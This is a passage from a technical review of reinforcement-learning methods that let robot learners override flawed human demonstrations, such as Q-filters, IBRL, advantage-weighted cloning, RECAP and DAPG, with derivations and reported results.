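| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | not reported | not reported |
| 4 blocks, stepwise | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, stepwise | 49% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks, stepwise | 4% | 32% | not reported | not reported |

Each figure is the median, over random seeds, of the best success rate that a run reached, which is a generous way to score a method whose performance fluctuates. The experiments used five seeds for three blocks, two for four and five blocks, and one for six. The gap between 99% and 1% on three blocks is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 32% on six blocks is based on a single run of each method.

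These figures show the value of combining demonstrations with reward, but they don't isolate the filter's effect. To test that, Nair and colleagues ran the system with the cloning loss always on. The unfiltered learner was slower with three blocks, but results on the taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the stepwise reward gives a stronger signal, so the learner relies less on the demonstrations and their flaws affect it less. Chance could also explain the mixed results, since each tower had only one or two seeds.

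The filter also had little to remove, because the researchers had already discarded every demonstration in which the tower fell.

### Adding a tolerance

A strict comparison can discard too much. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, loosened it. Their robot decides before each attempt whether to ask a person to take the controls or to rely on an automatic controller. A demonstration costs 1 and a failure costs 5, to reflect the person's time. One of the controllers learns from successful demonstrations and from reward, and it keeps the cloning loss wherever

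$$Q(s,a_d) > Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\epsilon\,\big|Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)\big|$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. In the lifting example, a tolerance of 0.02 lowers the threshold from 0.74 to about 0.725, so the demonstrated lift, at 0.70, still fails the filter. A tolerance of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.666, so the lift passes.

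The tolerance also corresponds to a number of extra steps. The discount factor was 0.99, so if the only reward comes at the goal and both actions lead there, each extra step lowers an action's value by 1%. A tolerance of 0.02 then keeps a demonstrated action that takes up to two steps longer than the actor's, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows up to ten, in episodes of at most 50 steps. With no tolerance, a one-step delay or a 1% error in the critic is enough for the filter to reject the demonstrated action.

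Rigter and colleagues compared tolerances of 0.02 and zero on a simulated arm that pushed blocks across a table, with 120 demonstrations and five runs of each version. With a tolerance of zero, the filter removed most of the demonstrations from the cloning loss and the arm learned more slowly. They don't analyze why so many demonstrations failed the test. A likely reason is that training moves the actor towards actions the critic rates highly, while the demonstrated actions stay fixed. The critic will then tend to rate a demonstrated action below the actor's, even when the two are equally good.

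A tolerance reduces wrongful overrides but causes some wrongful imitation, because the actor also copies actions that really are a little worse. Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and shrinking it, which would postpone close decisions until the critic has been trained more. The tolerance also scales with the Q-value, so in episodes of fixed length, subtracting a constant from every reward would change which demonstrations pass the filter without changing which action is better.

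### Demonstrations known to be flawed

In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) tested the filter on a harder problem, in which a robot handles fragile objects by controlling its stiffness, or how strongly it resists being pushed away from a commanded position. Stiffness is difficult to demonstrate because no sensor measures it directly, so they took 25 recordings of position commands and filled in the missing stiffness with the robot's built-in value. In these recordings, the gripper might close fully regardless of what it held. A robot that copied them would move the object to its target but probably crush it.

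The reward penalized both failure to reach the target and the estimated force on the object. Kim and colleagues compared five versions of the learner on a simulated pick-and-place task. It learned nothing useful without demonstrations, and with demonstrations but no filter it kept breaking the object during training. The filter made training much safer, and the full system reached a 100% success rate, with success defined as getting the object to the target intact.

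This is good evidence that a Q-filter can reject a specific bad habit while keeping the rest of a demonstration. But the result depended on the force penalty. If the reward had covered only the object's position, the critic would have had no basis for rating a crushing grip lower than a gentle one.

Kim and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of the filter. Overestimated Q-values obscure small differences between actions, and the filter's on-off switching makes the actor's gradients oscillate. When two actions have nearly equal ratings, a slight change in the critic can switch the whole cloning loss on or off. Their remedy was an "imitation regulator" that monitors the success rate. Once the rate passes a threshold (65% or 85%, depending on the task), the learner imitates its own past experience instead of the demonstrations. With the filter but no regulator, learning was slower and varied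 more between runs. SPReD, a more recent method by Zhu and colleagues, also targets the abrupt switch, using the uncertainty in the critics' ratings.

The filter also appears in systems with no human demonstrator. Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2021), in *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning*, used a path planner to generate demonstrations from positions that a robot arm had already visited. The planner assumed that the arm could move safely between neighboring positions, which was sometimes false, so some demonstrations led to collisions. On the hardest of three tasks, planned demonstrations raised the success rate of a DDPG learner from 68% to 92%. Luo and colleagues did not test the system without its Q-filter, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the filter.

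### When the comparison chooses the action

A robot training with a Q-filter always executes the actor's action, plus some exploration noise, because the comparison affects only the training loss. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) used the comparison to choose which action the robot executes.

Their method, IBRL, first trains a clone on the demonstrations and then freezes it. At every step the clone proposes an action $a^{IL}$, the actor proposes an action $a^{RL}$, and the robot executes the one with the higher rating:

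$$a^*=\underset{a\in\{a^{IL},\,a^{RL}\}}{\arg\max}\;Q(s,a)$$

The critic's training target makes the same choice in the next state:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\{a^{IL},\,a^{RL}\}}Q(s',a')$$

Each rating is the lower of two critics' estimates, a common guard against overestimation. The actor trains only to raise its ratings, so there is no cloning loss and no weight to tune for it. After training, the robot still chooses between the clone's proposal and the actor's.

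A Q-filter compares the learner's action with a recorded one, so it can operate only in recorded states. A policy cloned from the demonstrations can propose an action in any state, which extends the comparison to every situation the robot meets. Far from the recorded states, however, the proposed action is a guess about what the demonstrator would have done, so rejecting it doesn't necessarily mean overriding the demonstrator.

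The new target helps with the problem in the stalled tower, where the value of reaching for a block depended on how well the learner could place it. Suppose the arm holds a block above the tower, and the critic assigns a value of 0.6 to the clone's next action and 0.2 to the unskilled actor's. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the usual target for the previous move is 0.198. IBRL's target is 0.594 because it uses theValue of the clone's action. The critic can therefore learn to give good states a high value before the actor becomes competent.

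Choosing actions this way also affects which mistakes the learner can correct. If the critic overrates the actor's proposal, the robot tries it and gets a disappointing result, and the critic lowers its rating. If the critic underrates it, the robot executes the clone's action instead and gathers no evidence about the proposal. Hu and colleagues note that with a table of separate Q-values, the best action could stay rated below the clone's action forever, and the robot would keep imitating when it should not.

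Their solution is a soft version that picks each proposal with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, with $\beta=10$. If two actions are rated 0.74 and 0.70, it has a 60% chance of picking the higher-rated one. If the gap is 0.3, the chance is about 95%. The soft version worked better when the learner received exact object positions. It made little difference with camera images, possibly because updating the ratings for one image also changes them for many similar images. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on IBRL, presents soft selection as a safeguard against the same problem.

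On a physical robot, a mistaken override can also cause damage. Hu and colleagues recorded the range of gripper positions and rotations in the demonstrations, widened it modestly, and ended any episode with zero reward if the robot left that range. For a task with a metal hook, they also blocked off the space beneath the hook, where the arm would have hit it. These limits applied no matter how highly the critic rated an action.

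### Evidence for direct selection

Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with two strong alternatives. One, RLPD, fills half of every training batch with demonstrations. The other pretrains the actor by cloning, then adds a cloning loss whose weight falls as the critic comes to rate the current actor above the pretrained one. On four simple simulated tasks with three scripted demonstrations each, IBRL did about as well as the second method and better than RLPD. On a harder task, fitting a square nut over a peg using camera images and 50 human demonstrations, only IBRL solved the task within 500,000 steps, while the alternatives stayed below 60% success.

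Part of that lead came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of the actor network during training. Only IBRL used dropout in this comparison. When Hu and colleagues added it to the alternatives, some improved a great deal, but IBRL remained ahead.

They also trained real robot arms on three tasks and tested each final policy 20 times:

- **Lifting a foam block.** With the block at the edge of the camera's view, the clone failed every time and IBRL succeeded in 95% of attempts. The ten demonstrations included no such positions, so the learner was filling a gap in the recordings.
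- **Opening a drawer.** IBRL succeeded in every test after 10,000 steps of practice, when the alternatives rarely did.
- **Hanging a cloth on a hook.** IBRL beat the clone by 20 percentage points, or four attempts out of 20. Neither alternative matched the clone.

The cloth task comes closest to a test of overriding a good demonstrator, because the human grasped and released the cloth cleanly and the clone already did fairly well. IBRL sometimes finished in fewer steps than the clone. But a margin of four attempts is small, and a higher success rate does not measure how often the robot rejected a proposal that matched the human's action.

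Earlier in 2023, Zhang, Xu and Yu proposed a similar pairing in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their frozen policy normally comes from offline reinforcement learning, so it may already depart from the recorded actions before online training begins. Policy Expansion then adds a second, trainable policy. Each policy proposes an action, and the method chooses between them at random, with the higher-rated action more likely, much as soft IBRL does.

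Zhang and colleagues tested Policy Expansion on 15 simulated tasks in which robots walked or navigated mazes. They trained for a million steps offline and a million online, and repeated this with five seeds. Policy Expansion had the best overall score, although other methods matched it on some tasks. Performance dropped clearly when the old policy continued to train, which supports keeping it fixed as a fallback. They also tried freezing a plain clone trained on recordings without rewards, and this did about as well as the best alternative, or sometimes better. Even after training, the balance between the two policies shifted during a single attempt at a task, and each tended to take over in different parts of it.

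Policy Expansion uses the old policy to choose actions, whereas IBRL also uses the clone in the critic's targets. Hu and colleagues removed each use of the clone in turn. Both removals slowed learning, but removing it from the targets did more harm. The version without the clone in its targets is structured like Policy Expansion, but it starts from a clone and uses dropout, so this does not compare the two methods directly. Still, the result indicates that much of IBRL's advantage comes from better value estimates, on which every later override depends.

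## Advantage weighting: imitating better-rated actions more strongly

A Q-filter either keeps the cloning loss on a demonstrated action or drops it, however close the two ratings are. Advantage weighting instead multiplies the loss at each recorded step by a number that rises with the action's advantage, so the learner copies better actions more strongly.

### Where the exponential comes from

Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the policy that produced the recordings, which may be a mixture of several people. The aim is a new policy $\pi$ that favors actions with high advantages but stays close to $\mu$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if $\pi$ uses an action that $\mu$ never takes. For a single state, the problem is to maximize

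$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a)-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the data. A fixed limit on the divergence gives the same solution, with $\beta$ as the multiplier that enforces the limit. The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a second multiplier $\eta$. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$A(a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}+1\right)-\eta=0$$

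and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi(a)=\frac{\mu(a)\,\exp\big(A(a)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the data's policy with each action's probability multiplied by $\exp(A/\beta)$.

The learner still has to fit a network $\pi_\theta$ to this solution. The recorded actions already occur with the frequencies of $\mu$, so nobody needs to know $\mu$ itself. It is enough to minimize

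$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(A(s_i,a_i)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

over the $N$ recorded steps. In practice, most methods leave out $Z$, which would differ from state to state. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action, the logarithm becomes a squared distance, and the formula is the ordinary behavior cloning loss with a weight on each step.

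### What the temperature does

The constant $\beta$ is often called the temperature. The table shows its effect in a state where the demonstrators chose each of three actions equally often.

| Advantage | Hard filter | Weight, $\beta=1$ | New probability, $\beta=1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.5$ | New probability, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 2.72 | 67% | 7.39 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 24% | 1 | 12% |
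| −1 | 0 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.14 | 2% |

A very high temperature $\beta$ gives plain cloning, and a temperature near zero leaves only the action with the highest advantage. The average advantage rises from 0 under the data's policy to 0.58 with $\beta=1$ and 0.85 with $\beta=0.5$. The hard filter reaches 1, so it would be the better choice if the learner's advantages were perfect. A softer weight makes sense only if the critic is sometimes wrong.

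Suppose the critic's estimate of an advantage is off by $e$. The weight becomes

$$\exp\big((A+e)/\beta\big)=\exp(A/\beta)\cdot\exp(e/\beta)$$

so the error multiplies the correct weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. If the critic overrates an action by 0.5, the weight is 1.6 times too large with $\beta=1$, 2.7 times with $\beta=0.5$ and 148 times with $\beta=0.1$. Lowering the temperature lets the learner override more of what the demonstrators did, and it also lets a wrong critic do more damage.

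A hard filter and an exponential weight are vulnerable to different critic errors. If the critic overrates a recorded action by 0.2 when its true advantage is −0.1, the filter's weight jumps from 0 to 1, the same as for the best action, while the exponential weight with $\beta=1$ only rises from 0.90 to 1.11. If the critic instead overrates an excellent action by 2, the filter's weight stays at 1, but the exponential weight becomes 7.4 times too large, and a single step can dominate a training batch. Implementations often cap the weight for this reason. A cap of 20, for example, takes effect once the estimated advantage exceeds about three times $\beta$.

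Critic errors that average to zero still inflate the average weight, because the exponential raises the weight for an overestimate more than it lowers the weight for an equal underestimate. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average weight is too large by a factor of $\exp(\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, which is about 1.6 when $\sigma = \beta$ and 7.4 when $\sigma = 2\beta$. The learner then gives the most weight to states where the critic is noisiest.

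The temperature also has to suit the scale of the rewards. In the block-lifting example, the critic rated the operator's high lift 0.70 and the low path 0.74. With $\beta=1$, the low path gets only 1.04 times the weight of the high lift, so training is nearly the same as plain cloning. With $\beta=0.01$, it gets 55 times the weight.

### From MARWIL to implicit Q-learning

Five methods published between 2018 and 2021 established this kind of training. They use nearly the same policy step and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

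*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) introduced MARWIL, which rates a recorded action by taking the discounted reward that followed it and subtracting a learned value for the state. MARWIL doesn't need to estimate the value of untried actions, but an action's rating depends on what the demonstrator did next. For example, a clean grasp gets a poor rating if the operator drops the block two seconds later.

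Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used much the same weight in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), but in a repeating cycle. The learner acts, adds its attempts to a buffer, fits a policy to the buffer with weighted cloning, and acts again. The policy $\mu$ in the derivation is then a mixture of the learner's past policies and, if the buffer contains demonstrations, the demonstrator's policy.

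AWAC, which Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) designed for learning offline and then continuing online, replaces the recorded returns with a bootstrapped critic. The clean grasp can now keep a high rating, because in other recordings a held block often ends up on the tower. But the learner also takes on the critic's errors. The bootstrapped targets use the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy proposes, and these actions may not be in the data.

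*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), by Wang, Novikov and colleagues, compares an exponential weight with a binary one that keeps a recorded step only if its estimated advantage is positive. The binary version is close to a Q-filter, except that the policy never follows the critic's gradient. The paper also compares two baselines for the advantage. One is the average estimated value of several actions sampled from the learner's policy. The other is the highest of those values, which is stricter and keeps fewer recorded actions.

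Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021, avoids asking the critic about unrecorded actions at all. It trains a state value $V(s)$ on the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With $\tau=0.9$, the loss penalizes setting $V$ too low nine times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount. This pulls $V$ towards the Q-values of the best recorded actions. For three equally common actions with Q-values of 1, 0 and −1, $V$ is about 0.73, whereas the ordinary average is 0. The critic's target is $r+\gamma V(s')$, so an overestimated Q-value for an action nobody took can't enter it directly. Once the critic is trained, the policy step is the same exponentially weighted cloning. Implicit Q-learning and MARWIL write the weight as $\exp(\beta A)$, so a large $\beta$ in their notation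 corresponds to a small one here.

### Moving probability among recorded actions

In all five methods, the policy learns only by imitating recorded actions, some more strongly than others. The actor for Nair and colleagues' block-stacking arm also followed the critic's gradient.

Suppose every operator lifted the block to a height of 0.7 or 0.8, and the critic rates 0.5 above both. With a Q-filter, the cloning loss switches off and the gradient moves the actor towards 0.5. Weighted cloning can only move probability from 0.8 to 0.7, because the recordings contain no example at 0.5 to strengthen. This avoids a wrongful override if the critic is wrong about 0.5, but if the critic is right, it misses an improvement that the Q-filter would have allowed.

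The protection covers only actions outside the data. If the data contains both a good action and a bad one that the critic overrates, a weighted learner can still switch from the good action to the bad one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi, 2025) distinguishes demonstrators who are inconsistent ("variation suboptimality") from those who never show the best action ("support suboptimality"). Reweighting can make up for inconsistency but not for a missing best action. Weighted training gives each action a probability proportional to its weight times its frequency in the data, so an action that never appears in the data gets zero probability whatever its weight.

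One test of this used a simulated vehicle that had to steer to a goal. The programmed demonstrator picked a target speed between 0.2 and 1 metre per second and held it, so it never braked to a stop. Training weighted each motion exponentially by its total reward, not its advantage, and the learner kept adding its own attempts to the data. When the reward was for arriving and stopping, the learner still had some speed at the goal. Adding smooth random bumps to the motions it tried produced braking, which weighted training could then reinforce. A second method scored many varied motions with a learned reward model before choosing what to imitate, and it came close to a full stop.

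Very steep weights also worsened performance on some rewards. Pfrommer and colleagues suspect the policy became insensitive to the goal's position. In the extreme case, training would copy the single best-scoring motion regardless of where the goal was. Subtracting a state value, as an advantage does, reduces this problem because a motion no longer gets extra weight merely for starting close to an easy goal.

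A real network can also produce actions that nobody recorded. A policy trained with a squared loss predicts a weighted average, so recorded heights of 0.7 and 0.8 might give 0.74. Averaging is harmless for lift heights, but a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right could hit it by averaging the two routes. The robot systems described next use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a complete motion and can represent both routes without blending them.

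### Discarding the operator's mistakes

Robotics labs returned to these ideas in 2025 while training vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These models learn mainly by imitating human operators, whose recordings of delicate tasks contain many mistakes.

In *GR-RL*, Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a two-armed robot to thread a shoelace through the correct eyelet, which takes millimetre precision. Their weights are 0 or 1. They first train a critic on the recordings, with a reward for success at the end, and use its output as a measure of progress between 0 and 1. Because most recordings end in success, the critic would have few failures to learn from. Annotators therefore mark each moment when an operator starts to retry, and the researchers add a copy of the recording that ends there and counts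 as a failure.

The filter checks predicted progress over each short run of commands and leaves that step out of the cloning data if progress drops by more than a set threshold. This test doesn't compare the operator's action with an alternative, so it can show that the operator made matters worse but not what the operator should have done.

Cloning all the recordings gave a success rate of 45.7%, and cloning the filtered ones gave 61.6%. Adding mirror images of the remaining data, with left and right arms swapped, raised this to 72.7%. A final stage of online reinforcement learning brought it to 83.3%.

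The filter depends heavily on how the critic learns. Li and colleagues tried a simpler evaluator that predicts what fraction of a successful recording has elapsed. It often missed failures of a few millimetres, and its prediction barely changed when the robot put the lace down to get a better grip, a move the reinforcement-learning critic rated as a clear gain. They also found that a critic with unbounded outputs severely overestimated values, especially early in the task, and that predicting a distribution between 0 and 1 prevented this.

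### Finding where a mistake begins

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well value models detect an operator's mistakes. Many of these models learn from labels that rise steadily from 0 at the start of a successful recording to 1 at the end. The labels keep rising even when the operator misses a block and tries again, so the mistake is labeled as progress.

In retry-supervised value learning (ReTVL), annotators mark only the moment when a correction starts. The value model then trains on pairs of moments, learning to assign lower values around the mark than shortly before or after it. Elsewhere, it still trains on the steadily rising labels.

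The value model supplies the weights for cloning. If $\Delta V$ is the predicted gain in value over a short run of commands, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of such gains over the training data, the weight is approximately

$$w=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta V-(m-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. An average step gets 0.5, and a step two standard deviations below average gets 0. This weight is linear, so an error in $\Delta V$ shifts it by at most a proportional amount and can never push it above 1. The exponential formula has no such limit unless the designer adds a cap.

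For each of four tasks on a real robot arm, they trained the value model on 30 annotated recordings, used it to weight 200 mixed-quality recordings (80 for the spoon task), and tested each policy 20 times. The middle column of the table shows results with the same weighting, but with values from their own version of the value model in RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from RECAP-style values | Weights from ReTVL |
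|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The lead over RECAP-style values is small but consistent, at three or four attempts out of 20 on each of the four tasks. The comparison covers only one component of RECAP, not the complete method.

Qin and colleagues also had annotators mark bad actions in recordings kept out of training, which shows more directly whether the weights suppress the right steps. Plain cloning gives every action a weight of 1. The bad actions received an average weight of 0.54 with RECAP-style values and 0.11 with ReTVL. An average step gets about 0.5 under this weighting formula, so the RECAP-style values hardly distinguished the marked mistakes from ordinary actions. Their benefit to the policy presumably came from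 elsewhere, such as lower weights for hesitation or for parts of failed attempts.

A value model can track overall progress on a task well and still miss the drop in value after a mistake. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, scored best at rating later moments of clean recordings above earlier ones. But it rated the moment before a mistake above the retry point in only about 9% of comparisons, compared with 74% for ReTVL. Detecting these drops matters more than tracking overall progress when deciding which recorded actions to override. To detect them, ReTVL relies on the assumption that values fall and then recover around each mark, which may not hold when an operator retries as an experiment or when the correction fails.

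Even a perfect weight can only remove a bad example. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that a single number gives little information about what went wrong or how to correct it. They train policies with written descriptions of progress, action quality and the movement needed, and report better results than earlier methods on eight simulated tasks. Their labels come from hand-designed features such as the distance to an object, so someone has to supply that knowledge for each task.

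### RECAP and corrections from a live operator

The complete RECAP method, developed at Physical Intelligence and described in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), scores recorded actions largely by the time they save. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt incurs a large extra penalty. The value model predicts the reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. If it predicts 400 remaining steps now and 330 after the next 50, those 50 steps cut the predicted remainder by 70, so their advantage is +20. If it predicts 380 afterwards, the advantage is −30. An operator who hesitates therefore gets a negative advantage even without making a visible mistake.

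The value model learns from observed outcomes, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues accept that a bootstrapped critic could be better in principle, but they found their value model simple and highly reliable.

RECAP doesn't weight the loss by the advantage. It compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the network's input. The network trains on all the data, good and bad, and on the real task it always receives the positive label. In an ideal fit, the resulting policy is

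$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{positive})\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}\big[A(s,a)>\epsilon\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the threshold. This is the same policy that a hard filter would produce, and it has the same inability to choose actions outside the data. The practical difference is that the negative examples still help train the network instead of going to waste.

The researchers compared this with AWR on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. They attribute such problems to the way weighted regression discards or gives less weight to much of the data. However, the AWR policy started from a model trained without advantage labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using weights instead of labels.

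RECAP then repeats a cycle in which the robot attempts the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and both networks train again. On varied laundry and espresso making, adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a stricter T-shirt test, the collar had to face up and the shirt started in a position where the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, raised the success rate to 97%.

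In some of the other tasks, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. RECAP labels these corrections as positive regardless of the value model's estimate. The 2025 paper calls this reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. In the 2026 conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin and colleagues say they chose not to derive these labels from the estimated advantages so that the policy would treat corrections as good examples. They compare the rule to DAgger, an older interactive imitation learning method that treats a person's interventions as expert behavior.

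During RECAP's pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, the value model can label any of the operators' actions negative. When RECAP first trains on a particular task, it labels all of that task's demonstrations positive, which gave slightly better results. After that, training uses updated labels, except that live corrections remain positive.

There is a plausible reason to trust people more in these moments, though Amin and colleagues don't make this argument. An operator takes over when the robot is in an unusual and awkward position, where the value model has had little data to learn from. The right first move may also be to back away or put something down, which a model that counts the remaining steps can rate as lost progress. Without the rule, the learner could override the correction meant to stop its mistake.

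The drawback is that the robot learns to imitate the operator's corrections even when they are slow or clumsy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act in the best way and that taking over can itself disrupt the task. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to refine the rest. A version trained without those attempts did worse on folding T-shirts and shorts. They also list the labeling rule among the design choices that need more systematic study.

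*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots for shops. It adapts RECAP to a model with separate networks for perception and movement, and again labels human corrections as positive regardless of their estimated advantage.

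## Imitation losses that fade during training

Advantage weights and Q-filters rely on the learner's value estimates, which are least reliable early in training. Other methods instead set the weight of the imitation loss by how long training has run. The learner copies its demonstrator closely at first, and the weight then shrinks until the learner trains on the reward alone.

### Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient

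In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen in its fingers. Their method, Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG), starts by cloning 25 successful demonstrations of each task. The cloned policies usually failed. The hammering policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations do contain good swings, so DAPG keeps using the demonstrations in its second stage, when the hand learns from reward.

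The second stage uses a policy gradient, which makes actions from the hand's latest attempts more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DAPG adds a second sum, over the demonstrations:

$$g=\sum_{i\in B}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)+w_k\sum_{j\in D}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$$

$$w_k=\lambda_0\,\lambda_1^{k}\,\max_{i\in B}A_i$$

Here $B$ is the latest batch of steps from the hand's own attempts, $A_i$ is the advantage of step $i$, $D$ is the set of demonstrated steps, and $k$ is the iteration number. Rajeswaran and colleagues set $\lambda_0$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_1$ to 0.95 in every experiment.

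Ideally, the weight of each demonstrated action would be its own advantage, but computing that would take extra attempts or further assumptions. DAPG instead uses the largest advantage in the latest batch of attempts, which treats every demonstrated action as equal to the learner's best action in that batch. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the demonstrations are at least as good as the learner's actions at the start, but that the extra term becomes an unwanted bias once the learner has caught up.

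If the largest advantage stays constant, the weight halves every 13.5 iterations and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 90. Each iteration is 200 two-second attempts, so the weight takes about an hour and a half of robot time to halve and about ten hours to fall to 1%.

The next table shows how much practice the hand needed to reach a 90% success rate. DAPG received a reward only for completing the task. The learner without demonstrations had an easier reward, which the researchers designed to guide it through each step.

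| Task | DAPG | Reward only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 52 iterations (5.8 hours) | 880 iterations (98 hours) | 17 |
| Hammer a nail | 55 iterations (6.1 hours) | 448 iterations (50 hours) | 8 |
| Open a latched door | 42 iterations (4.7 hours) | 146 iterations (16 hours) | 3.5 |
| Turn a pen | 30 iterations (3.3 hours) | 864 iterations (96 hours) | 29 |

With the completion reward alone and no demonstrations, the hand learned only the pen task, which took 2,900 iterations. The paper describes DAPG as almost 30 times faster at moving the ball, but its table gives a ratio of 17 for the ball and 29 for the pen. The pen demonstrations came from a trained program because people could not feel the pen in virtual reality. Hands trained with demonstrations also moved more like human hands.

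These results are good evidence that demonstrations reduce the practice needed, but weaker evidence about the effect of fading the imitation loss. When the hands reached 90% success, the factor $0.95^k$ was still between 6% and 21%, so they had done most of their learning before the demonstrations lost their influence. All the demonstrations were also successful, so they contained few bad actions for the learner to stop imitating as the loss faded.

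### Errors of timing

DAPG gives every demonstrated action the same weight at a given iteration, regardless of its quality. As the weight falls, the learner therefore becomes free to depart from good and bad actions at the same rate.

Take the block-lifting arm again. Suppose the operator lifts to a height of 0.80 while the learner's value estimates favor 0.50, and that each preference pulls on the actor through a squared distance. If the imitation loss has weight $w$ and the learner's own preference has weight 1, the actor settles at

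$$a=\frac{0.50+0.80\,w}{1+w}$$

The lift is 0.65 when $w=1$, about 0.53 when $w=0.1$, and 0.50 when $w=0.01$. The calculation is the same whether the low path saves time or knocks the tower over. In the second case, a Q-filter might correct itself once the critic had learned from the falling blocks. With a fading loss, the learner has to recover through its own practice, because the pull towards the high lift doesn't come back.

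A schedule therefore goes wrong through bad timing. If the weight falls too fast, the learner loses good advice before it can use it and makes wrongful overrides. In the hammering task, advice on the swing is of little use until the hand can hold the hammer. With a factor of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the weight would reach 1% after 21 iterations, possibly before the hand had a reliable grip. If the weight falls too slowly, the learner keeps copying the demonstrator's mistakes after it could do better. A factor of 0.99 would leave 61% of the weight at iteration 50 and take 458 iterations to reach 1%.

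A single schedule can fade imitation too late for one part of a task and too early for another, because the learner may surpass the demonstrated grip long before it masters the swing. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that DAPG was not very sensitive to its constants. That is plausible for successful demonstrations, since copying them for too long does little harm, but it may not hold for poor ones.

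### A falling weight against a Q-filter

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience*, compared the two approaches directly. For each of three simulated walking robots, they trained a clone on 100 recordings of mixed quality. Their learner, TD3fG, uses TD3, a successor to DDPG that takes the lower of two critics' estimates. An imitation loss pulls the actor towards the action the clone would take in the same state.

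The weight of this loss fell linearly from 3 to 0 over the first 300,000 of 750,000 training steps, while the weight of the critic's ratings rose from 0.2 to 1. The alternative version replaced the falling weight with a Q-filter that evaluated the clone's action. The table shows the total reward each version earned.

| Robot | No demonstrations | Clone | Falling weight | Q-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
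| Ant (four legs) | 2,376 | 3,961 | 4,704 | 1,810 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,102 | 5,275 | 7,602 | 1,631 |
| Walker2d | 2,319 | 1,944 | 4,065 | 3,156 |

The filter did worse on all three robots, by 62%, 79% and 22%. The paper's text gives a loss of about 20% for both Ant and Walker2d, but this matches the table only for Walker2d.

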